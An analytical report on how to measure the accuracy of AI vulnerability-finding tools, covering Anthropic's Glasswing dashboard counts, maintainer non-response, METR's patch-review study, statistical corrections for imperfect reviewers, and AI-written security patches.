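
### What each number counts

| Count | 2 November 2026 | What qualifies a finding |
|---|---|---|
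| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude produced a distinct crash or suspected flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm examined it |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm judged it to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainers received a finding that a firm had confirmed |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainers received it without that check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | A maintainer responded to the report |
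| Patched upstream | 629 | A patch appeared after the report |

Anthropic also writes that it has "disclosed" the 5,087 vulnerabilities. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that this means Anthropic told the maintainers, and the public may still know nothing about the vulnerabilities.

According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "acknowledged" means only that the maintainer responded, so the 71 per cent of reports in this group may include some that maintainers declined.

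A patch counts whether or not the maintainer ever replied. The maintainer may have fixed the flaw because someone else reported it, or while rewriting the code for another reason. But Anthropic probably misses some patches. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, some projects fix flaws without an advisory, and the company then relies on Claude to find the change. The 629 may therefore undercount repaired flaws and overstate how many maintainers Anthropic persuaded.

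The 3,225 direct reports make up 63 per cent of the total, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. In May it wrote that such reports went to maintainers who had asked for them. In November it described a maintainer's request as one occasion for sending them, which suggests that some now go to projects that didn't ask.

CVE records and GitHub advisories can't make up for the missing verdicts either. Anthropic counts 733 of them, including some for flaws that nobody has patched yet. They also don't match findings one to one, since one advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three findings, and one finding in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVE records.

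### The security firms' standard

Six outside security firms review findings for Anthropic. They try to reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. Their judgements produce the dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent, which is 6,009 divided by 6,376.

This is a useful second standard because the firms give a verdict on what they examine, while a maintainer may never answer. But it is broader than the standard most maintainers use. A finding counts as valid even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. Anthropic includes such findings because it learns the maintainers' view only after sending the report. The 94.2 per cent is therefore more comparable to the 91 per cent of OSS-Scanner findings that curl considered real problems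 than to the 11 per cent that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities.

The rate also covers only 17 per cent of the candidates, and the firms did not receive a random selection. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed findings may have been the most promising ones. In Anthropic's May figures, Claude had rated 27 per cent of all candidates high or critical, but roughly 92 per cent of those reviewed. Severe findings may be easier or harder to get right than minor ones, so the rate for the other 31,590 candidates could be well above or below 94 per cent.

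The rise in the confirmation rate is also odd. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 26 August: 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, or 91.4 per cent. By November the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone can't account for this, so Anthropic must have reclassified at least 65 older findings as valid or removed some failures from the count. Either could be a reasonable correction, but the notes on changes between updates don't mention one.

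The firms gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 77 per cent high or critical and the firms 76 per cent, although the firms rated far fewer critical (189, compared with Claude's 302). Maintainers have disagreed with Claude much more often, as VulnCheck's figures below show. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before choosing their own, their agreement would be less independent than it looks.

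### The mathematics of missing verdicts

Suppose a tool sends *n* reports. Maintainers confirm *c* of them, reject *r* and leave the remaining *u* unresolved. The valid share by their standard lies between *c*/*n*, if they would reject every unresolved report, and (*c* + *u*)/*n*, if they would confirm every one. The gap between these bounds is *u*/*n*, the proportion of reports without a verdict.

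Liu and colleagues sent 53 AI bug reports, of which 37 were judged valid, two were refused and 14 were unresolved. The valid share is therefore between 70 and 96 per cent, depending on how the unresolved reports are decided. curl gave a verdict on all 45 OSS-Scanner findings, so the valid share there is a single figure, 11 per cent.

Counting only the reports with a clear verdict gives *c*/(*c* + *r*), which is the right share of valid reports only if valid and invalid reports are equally likely to get a verdict. The next table shows how the estimate can go wrong otherwise, using an invented batch of 1,000 reports, 600 of them valid.

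| How maintainers behave | Confirmed | Rejected | Unresolved | *c*/(*c* + *r*) | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject most bad reports quickly, take longer over good ones | 300 | 320 | 380 | 48% | 30–68% |
| Answer most good reports, ignore most bad ones | 480 | 80 | 440 | 86% | 48–92% |

The correct figure is 60 per cent in both rows. The bounds contain it, but the simpler calculation is too low in the first row and too high in the second. Real maintainers could behave as in either row. They may answer bad reports more often, because a refusal may need only a link to the threat model, whereas a confirmation commits the project to a fix and an advisory. But a tired maintainer may also leave a hopeless report unanswered and work on a good one instead.

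For Anthropic's reports, *n* is 5,087. There is no published figure for *c*, so the floor has to be calculated from patches instead of confirmations, which gives 629/5,087, or 12.4 per cent. The ceiling is 1 − *r*/*n*, but *r* is unknown, so it could be anything up to 100 per cent. It would be 90 per cent if maintainers had rejected 500 reports and 61 per cent if they had rejected 2,000.

The 12.4 per cent figure is therefore the lowest share compatible with the patches, not an estimate of Claude's accuracy, and it assumes that a patch means the maintainer agreed with the report. Since projects also fix ordinary bugs, the minimum for confirmed vulnerabilities is lower still. By the security firms' standard, the minimum is 37 per cent, because all 1,862 reports that went through review passed.

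### Fewer replies than in May

A copy of the dashboard from 22 May, also by Anthropic (2026), allows a comparison over about five months.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| No acknowledgement | 145 (9%) | 1,452 (29%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Between the two dates, the number of Anthropic's reports roughly tripled, while the number of unacknowledged reports grew tenfold. Reports rose by 3,491 and acknowledgements by 2,184, or 63 acknowledgements for every 100 additional reports.

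Part of the fall may come from who received the reports. In May, 71 per cent had gone directly to maintainers who had asked for them, and someone who asks for reports will probably answer. Before the November update, Anthropic found that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones. It stopped counting those and some that it had withdrawn, so the two percentages describe somewhat different sets of reports.

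Some of the reports may also have been too recent for a verdict. According to a September analysis by the security company VulnCheck, the ledger's late-August edition contained 2,298 findings that Anthropic had reported, including those since fixed. By 2 November, 68 days later, there were about 5,080. If Anthropic listed the reports soon after sending them, more than half were less than ten weeks old, and some maintainers had barely had time to read them.

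### Why maintainers don't answer

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity to handle reports, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic added that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only include bugs already patched. Those still waiting may take much longer.

If the 5,087 reports were spread evenly across the 680 projects, each project would receive seven or eight. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a report takes one to eight hours to review, so each project would need roughly 7 to 60 hours. Many small teams could find that time over a few months if Anthropic were the only one sending them reports.

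*Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in Adventures in Nodeland, is by a triager for Node.js, the widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. The triager alone receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, and the project usually gets three to five duplicates. Reviewing 20 reports for an hour each would take half a working week, and reviewing 40 for eight hours each would take eight weeks, so one person can't give every report a long review.

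The author copes by having an AI agent read the reports. The author then challenges the agent's conclusions until it either explains at length why a report falls outside the threat model or, more rarely, convinces the author that the flaw is real. After some damaging false acceptances, the author now has a much higher threshold for accepting a report, which probably prevents more of them but raises the risk of false rejections. The author also pays much more attention to a report after noticing a human on the other side, so two reports of the same flaw could be treated differently because of how they were written.

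Some projects have nobody left to answer reports. In the audit of research papers, about 6 per cent of the CVEs were in software that seemed abandoned. The share may be lower among the projects Anthropic targeted, because it chose them for their importance, but even a heavily used library can depend on one person who has lost interest.

In other cases the maintainers have answered, but the public can't see their answers. The ledger doesn't show a finding's project or bug type until its disclosure window closes. For reports sent before January 2027, Anthropic normally allows 90 days for a fix, and it has waited another 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. If a maintainer confirmed a flaw in the first week but is still testing the fix, the public can't tell that report from one nobody has opened.

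### curl closes its inbox for a month

In July 2026 curl refused every vulnerability report, whatever its quality. Stenberg announced the pause two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The reporting form would close on 1 July and reopen on the morning of 3 August, and the maintainers would also ignore reports sent to the security email address.

*What the bliss taught us* (2026), by Stenberg, describes the result. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Someone had warned the project that the rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) require curl to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted the risk that curl's supervising body might have to assign a CVE number in an emergency, but nobody needed one.

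Several other open-source projects followed curl's example. An evaluator who sent them reports in those weeks would have received no verdicts, whether or not the flaws were real. Stenberg also expected a backlog in August with more duplicates than usual, so a tool whose report waited until then might lose credit for a flaw it had found first.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, at first thought curl's pause went too far. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) explains why he could no longer find an argument against it. Maintainers used to owe reporters a quick answer because the reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now both maintainers and attackers can run a language model on the code. The scarce resource is the time to work out which findings are real, and a stranger's report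 is about as likely to be useful as a model's raw output.

Valsorda quotes two replies that qualify this. Frederik Braun argues that some reports still deserve special treatment, and that projects should publish threat models and hold reporters to a higher standard. Valsorda agrees that maintainers need a way to recognise the most severe reports and those from people they trust. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, would rely more on relationships with trusted reporters. That might work well for Anthropic, which is easy to identify, but less well for an unknown researcher.

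If many projects adopted Valsorda's view, non-response would become more common but easier to interpret. A project that ignores all outside reports ignores good and bad ones alike, so its silence doesn't bias the confirmation rate at other projects. But the projects that still answer may be unusual. They probably have more staff, and an AI tool may find fewer flaws in their code.

### VulnCheck's criticisms

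VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has examined the ledger repeatedly in posts that also advertise its products. The German site KIberblick, which compared VulnCheck's claims with the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026), thinks this commercial interest helps explain the posts' sharp tone. KIberblick isn't neutral either, because it runs its own AI search for vulnerabilities.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), company researcher Patrick Garrity points out that the ledger marks 217 findings as fixed and 419 as withdrawn. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a mistake, because the ledger's definitions also let Anthropic withdraw an entry when the flaw was already known, or when an edit to its details creates a new fingerprint and a new entry. Most withdrawn entries never show a reason, so outsiders can't tell how many were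 mistakes. Even if all of them were, they would be 6 per cent of the ledger.

"Fixed" is also narrower than "patched upstream". KIberblick notes that the 217 are among the 629 patches on the dashboard. VulnCheck counts only 15 new fixes since its September analysis, while the dashboard's patch total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the details. But the 45-day wait after a patch can't fully explain it. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by 26 August, and 68 days later only 217 entries were marked as fixed. Unless Anthropic had since dropped many of those findings as duplicates, it was late in publishing the details of around 200 of them or had extended the wait.

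The ledger labels a finding "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own. If an outsider had reported the flaw first, the ledger lists the entry as "withdrawn" or adds a separate note. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic held on to them, and VulnCheck's November post also presents the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as proof. But that count doesn't measure outside discoveries, and it isn't comparable with August's because the two entries then were labeled "merged".

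In his September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) gives better evidence for the same worry. He identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic now agrees that people are rediscovering each other's bugs more often. Many of the reports it counts as duplicates were among those it had already sent, so a maintainer may have had to read about the same flaw twice.

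Some of the totals differ because the ledger's "disclosed" filter seems to include fixed findings, which Anthropic had also disclosed. VulnCheck suspects a bug because the filter returns too many entries. EconoTimes gives 5,087 entries marked disclosed, while *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 4,866, leaving out the 217 fixed ones. Adding those back gives 5,083, which leaves four entries unexplained.

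Other mismatches are harder to excuse. In September, the separate CVE list had 70 entries while the main ledger showed 82. For GitHub advisories, the figures were 49 and 77. Anthropic withholds identifiers until a finding's window closes, which explains why both lists are shorter than the dashboard's total, but not why the two public lists differ from each other.

About 3,200 of the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn had gone to maintainers without any outside review, but Poireault's press coverage describes all 5,276 as validated vulnerabilities.

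The 94.2 per cent rate doesn't cover the first 34 OSS-Scanner reports on which curl published a view, because they went out without human review. Curl had rejected 19 of them, which is part of why VulnCheck doubts the rate. By definition, duplicates and won't-fix findings don't lower the rate either. But Garrity is right that the rate hasn't been corrected using maintainers' judgments, and readers who see "true positive" on a dashboard could easily assume that maintainers had agreed.

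His strongest criticism is of the severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. On the dashboard, Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw.

Help Net Security gives an example from Temporal, a system for running long business processes, in which Claude found a real flaw but misjudged who could reach it. Claude rated the flaw Critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

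Schneier, who does not sell vulnerability data, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the data looked odd and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He wrote this in June, when Anthropic had published only 27 of the ledger's findings in full. Anthropic has since named many more on the dashboard, but most of the 7,349 entries still show only a fingerprint, a date and, in some cases, a status with severity ratings.

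### What shorter deadlines will reveal

More of those details should appear soon. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens the disclosure window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

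Anthropic also admits that some serious findings have passed the old 90-day deadline without publication. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports. Engineers outside the company will then be able to test the findings, including ones the maintainers never confirmed or rejected.

A short deadline won't necessarily produce more verdicts, and an overloaded maintainer may respond by merging a quick defensive fix. Anthropic says it will continue to agree on a pace with projects before sending them many findings. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, also allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress.

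A random sample would narrow the bounds faster. Anthropic could pick 200 of the 4,458 reports without a patch and ask maintainers for a verdict on each, paying them for their time if necessary. If they confirmed 120, the estimated share confirmed among unpatched reports would be 60 per cent, plus or minus about seven points. Counting the 629 patched findings as confirmed would bring the overall share to about 65 per cent.

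Outsiders couldn't draw this sample from the published reports. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, and most of the 3,225 direct reports are probably in that group. The ledger also doesn't name a finding's project until Anthropic discloses the finding.

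## Would maintainers merge the same patch twice? METR's test and reports that come with fixes

Even if maintainers answered every report on Anthropic's ledger, some of their verdicts would be wrong. Finding out how many would require showing maintainers cases with known answers, and nobody appears to have published such a test for vulnerability reports. The closest substitute is a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR gave maintainers some ordinary patches that had already been merged into their projects, and they accepted only 68 per cent of them.

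### Old patches in a new review

SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on each AI-written solution. METR studied whether maintainers would merge the solutions that pass.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the grader. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written for the same kinds of problem and that the projects had merged.

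The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project restored to its state at the time. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any objection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge.

The maintainers accepted about 32 of the 47 human patches, but they rated around 85 per cent of the 47 as at least four fifths of the way to being ready. At least half of the 15 patches they rejected must therefore have needed only modest changes.

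Even after adjusting for the 68 per cent, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the grader. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. With the later Claude models, more of the objections were about style.

Those results are out of date as a measure of AI. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and each model had one attempt, with no chance to revise its patch after feedback. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects improving models to close such gaps quickly. But the 68 per cent comes from people reviewing other people's code, so better models don't make it out of date.

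### What else could explain the 68 per cent

The study didn't ask reviewers to repeat their own decisions, so it doesn't show that about a third of merge decisions are random. A reviewer may have been looking at a patch that a colleague had merged, and might have objected to it at the time too. Some of the refusals probably reflect noise, though, since the reviewers thought most of the patches were nearly ready.

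The reviewers also had less information than usual. The automated checks that normally run on each change don't work on a restored copy, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed tests. The original discussion was probably missing too. In a post about flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI says that merged code often results from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and doesn't always match the written description of the problem. Someone who hadn't followed the exchange could reasonably ask for changes. Projects may also have raised their standards since the original merge.

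The 68 per cent figure could also be too high, because a maintainer who recognised an old patch would know that the project had merged it and might approve it with little scrutiny.

The sample is also only 47 patches, so with sampling error alone the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent. METR's published error bars leave out this uncertainty. The gap between the grader and the maintainers was 18 percentage points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. One person judged all the Sphinx patches and another judged all the pytest patches, so the difference between those two projects could come from the projects' standards or from the individual reviewers.

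None of these patches was chosen as a security fix, and the reviewers were deciding whether code was good enough to merge. Confirming a crash by running a proof of concept depends much less on the maintainer's taste. Deciding whether the crash is a vulnerability takes more judgement, and curl's team once confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday and then retracted the confirmation. The 68 per cent figure is a reason to measure how consistently maintainers judge security reports, but it is a poor estimate of that consistency.

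### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If someone did know how often maintainers err, they could correct a confirmation rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain where it comes from. Accepted reports are of two kinds, real flaws that maintainers recognised and mistaken reports that got past them:

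observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that maintainers accept 40 per cent of a tool's reports, and that their review has a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of real flaws is then (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.35 / 0.63, or about 56 per cent. Out of 100 reports, maintainers would accept about 38 of the 56 real flaws and about 2 of the 44 mistakes, which makes 40.

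The answer depends heavily on the two values, so the next table changes one at a time and keeps the accepted share at 40 per cent. The sensitivities of 0.54 and 0.80 are the ends of the range of chance error around METR's figure.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.54 | 0.95 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 47% |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 59% |
| 0.68 | 0.80 | 42% |

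METR's adjustment is a special case of the formula. It divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34 per cent becomes 50, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. The study has little evidence on whether that is true. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable patch for only one problem. METR counts that as the grader's mistake, but it could have been the maintainer's. METR also did not pick these patches at random, so they can't establish how often maintainers reject bad patches.

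At low confirmation rates, the two kinds of error can nearly cancel out. curl confirmed 11 per cent of OSS-Scanner's findings as vulnerabilities. Correcting for both errors with the same illustrative values would lower that figure to about 10 per cent, because the false findings curl confirmed would slightly outnumber the real vulnerabilities it missed.

The formula can also break down when maintainers accept real flaws hardly more often than mistaken reports, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to nearly 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable. For example, if maintainers accepted 50 per cent of real flaws and 45 per cent of mistakes, a one-point change in the observed share would move the estimate by 20 points. The formula can even give a negative share, which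 means the assumed values cannot be right for that batch.

### How to measure maintainers' errors

Edwards and colleagues say that perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula is the lack of good information about sensitivity and specificity. For vulnerability reports, those two values would have to come from cases where someone other than the maintainers had established whether the report was correct. The audit of research papers had no such cases, and Anthropic's security firms apply a broader standard than maintainers do.

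METR's 0.68 was measured on patches, so applying it to vulnerability reports is risky. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI models that check the work of other AI systems, warns against measuring sensitivity on one kind of unit and applying it to another. Such values also differ between projects and change over time, as curl's stricter standard for low-severity flaws shows.

Planting known cases among the reports would be a better way to get them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for AI judges with a calibration set of examples whose answers are known. For maintainers, the set would need real vulnerabilities, each with a working attack that falls within the project's threat model. It would also need convincing reports that specialists had already disproved, such as ones that mistake documented behaviour for a flaw. Researchers could restore old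 code in private copies, as METR did, and rewrite all the reports in one style so that maintainers couldn't use the wording to tell which were real.

The mistaken reports matter as much as the real ones. In a worked example, Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV rate of 5.3 per cent among 225 pregnant people to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which earlier researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

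A security test would need several hundred cases. For a batch of 1,000 reports with the illustrative values above, the 56 per cent figure would be uncertain by about 13 points either way with 50 planted cases of each kind, and by about 8 points with 200 of each. At one to eight hours per report, maintainers would spend 400 to 3,200 hours on those 400 cases. An AI company that wants to cite their verdicts could pay for that time.

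The projects would have to agree to the test beforehand, because secretly sending false reports would waste volunteers' limited time and could lead someone to merge a harmful change. But maintainers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. Researchers would also tend to choose clear-cut cases, where they can be sure of the answers, and this would make maintainers look more reliable than they are on borderline reports. Unanswered reports would still need the bounds used for Anthropic's ledger.

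An easier test could measure consistency without establishing which vulnerabilities are real. If two maintainers of the same project separately judged the same 100 reports, the share on which they disagreed would show how much a verdict depends on who reviews the report.

### Patch the Planet

AI reports increasingly include a proposed fix. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI runs a larger effort, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits.

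According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), each collaboration starts with a conversation about what the maintainers need. Trail of Bits engineers then use OpenAI's models to search the code. They reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before anything reaches a maintainer. They also write patches, and maintainers decide which ones to use.

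A snapshot of the dashboard from Trail of Bits covers 70 codebases.

| Category | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and confirmed | 1,357 | 67% |
| Fix open | 213 | 10% |
| Fix merged | 466 | 23% |
| All potential bugs reported | 2,036 | 100% |

The 1,357 "confirmed" findings are all those without an open or merged fix, since the three categories add up exactly to the total. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* labels the same category "awaiting patch" in a slightly later snapshot. The total also includes reports closed during triage, and some of those closures could be refusals. The confirmation OpenAI describes is the engineers' own review, done before the maintainers see a finding.

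Maintainers have merged the fixes for 69 per cent of the 679 reports that came with a patch. That is close to METR's 68 per cent only by coincidence, because the other 213 are still open and may not have drawn objections from anyone. The dashboard has no category for patches that maintainers refused.

It also doesn't show which findings the maintainers regarded as vulnerabilities. It lists 21 findings in curl, each with a link to a fix, and rates ten of them medium severity. When curl's maintainers judged a list of 22 issues from a Trail of Bits engineer in June, they treated only one as a vulnerability. The two lists may not match exactly, but most of these fixes were probably for what the maintainers call just a bug.

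Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 pull requests from the first week, of which projects had merged 37. These figures also include other work, such as new tests, security scanning and features that maintainers had been meaning to add.

The strongest evidence from that week comes from aiohttp, a Python library for web programs. Trail of Bits privately reported several problems, including one that could send login details in response to a request from the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, so they must have understood the problems.

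### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an AI agent that writes security patches. Popa and Flynn (2025) report in *Introducing CodeMender* that, by October 2025, open-source projects had merged 72 of its fixes in six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches projects rejected, so an acceptance rate can't be calculated.

CodeMender also makes preventive changes. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks against reading or writing outside a buffer. The checks could block many future attacks, but a maintainer can merge the annotations without agreeing that any particular flaw exists.

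Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender patches to some reports from OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that the system tests whether each patch stops the crash without breaking anything else. Google engineers also review the patches during the trial period, and projects can opt out. Kilian and Ingram concede that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more time to review than they were worth.

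OSS-Fuzz reports start from a crash the fuzzer has already produced, so there is seldom doubt that something is wrong. Whether maintainers merge the patch therefore depends mainly on the quality of CodeMender's repair. If an AI model had instead reported a flaw from reading code, maintainers would have to judge both whether the flaw was real and whether the repair was good.

### How a supplied patch changes the verdict

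A good patch, like those that OpenSSL adopted from AISLE, makes a report easier to accept because the maintainer doesn't have to work out a repair. That helps users when the flaw is real, but it also makes it more tempting for maintainers to merge a defensive fix when the flaw doesn't matter or doesn't exist.

A hypothetical example shows how including patches can make merges weaker evidence that a vulnerability is real. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports of real vulnerabilities and 100 of harmless oddities. Without patches, they make a change in response to 70 of the vulnerability reports and 10 of the others. With patches, they merge 90 and 50. Users get 20 more vulnerabilities fixed, but the share of merged changes that fix a vulnerability falls from 88 to 64 per cent. An evaluator who counted every merged change as a confirmed vulnerability would report that the tool's success rate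 rose from 40 to 70 per cent, although its findings were the same.

A bad patch has the opposite effect, because maintainers may reject it even though the flaw is real. The password-manager company 1Password tested how often AI models write bad ones. It asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recent, serious vulnerabilities, and analysed 6,080 of the resulting patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

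| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

All six flaws were real, but a perfect reviewer who merged only clean fixes would have rejected 74 per cent of the patches. An evaluator who took each rejection to mean that the flaw was not real would have been wrong in every case.

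These rates don't describe AI patches in general, because the researchers deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes and sometimes gave the models wrong information. With carefully checked information, the share of clean fixes rose to 31 per cent. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). 1Password later acknowledged that its constraints may have held the models back, and CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the company didn't test newer models such as Mythos. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer whose patches from Patch the Planet needed only minor tweaks, though Trail of Bits chose which testimonials to publish.

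Bad patches can also get through review. More than a third of the patches that 1Password classed as fixing the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI programs, the models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input, when a sound fix would have replaced the component that ran the input as code. If a maintainer merged the weaker patch, the vulnerability would be counted as fixed even though a different input might still reach it.

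Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion by asking maintainers separately whether the flaw is real, whether it is a vulnerability, and whether they want the patch. To measure the patch's influence directly, a company could, with the projects' agreement, send a random half of its reports with patches and hold back the patches for the rest until the maintainers had given a verdict. The findings in the two halves would be alike, so any large difference in the share that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities would be due to the patches. For dangerous flaws, the company should send the patch straight away, because holding it back would leave users exposed.
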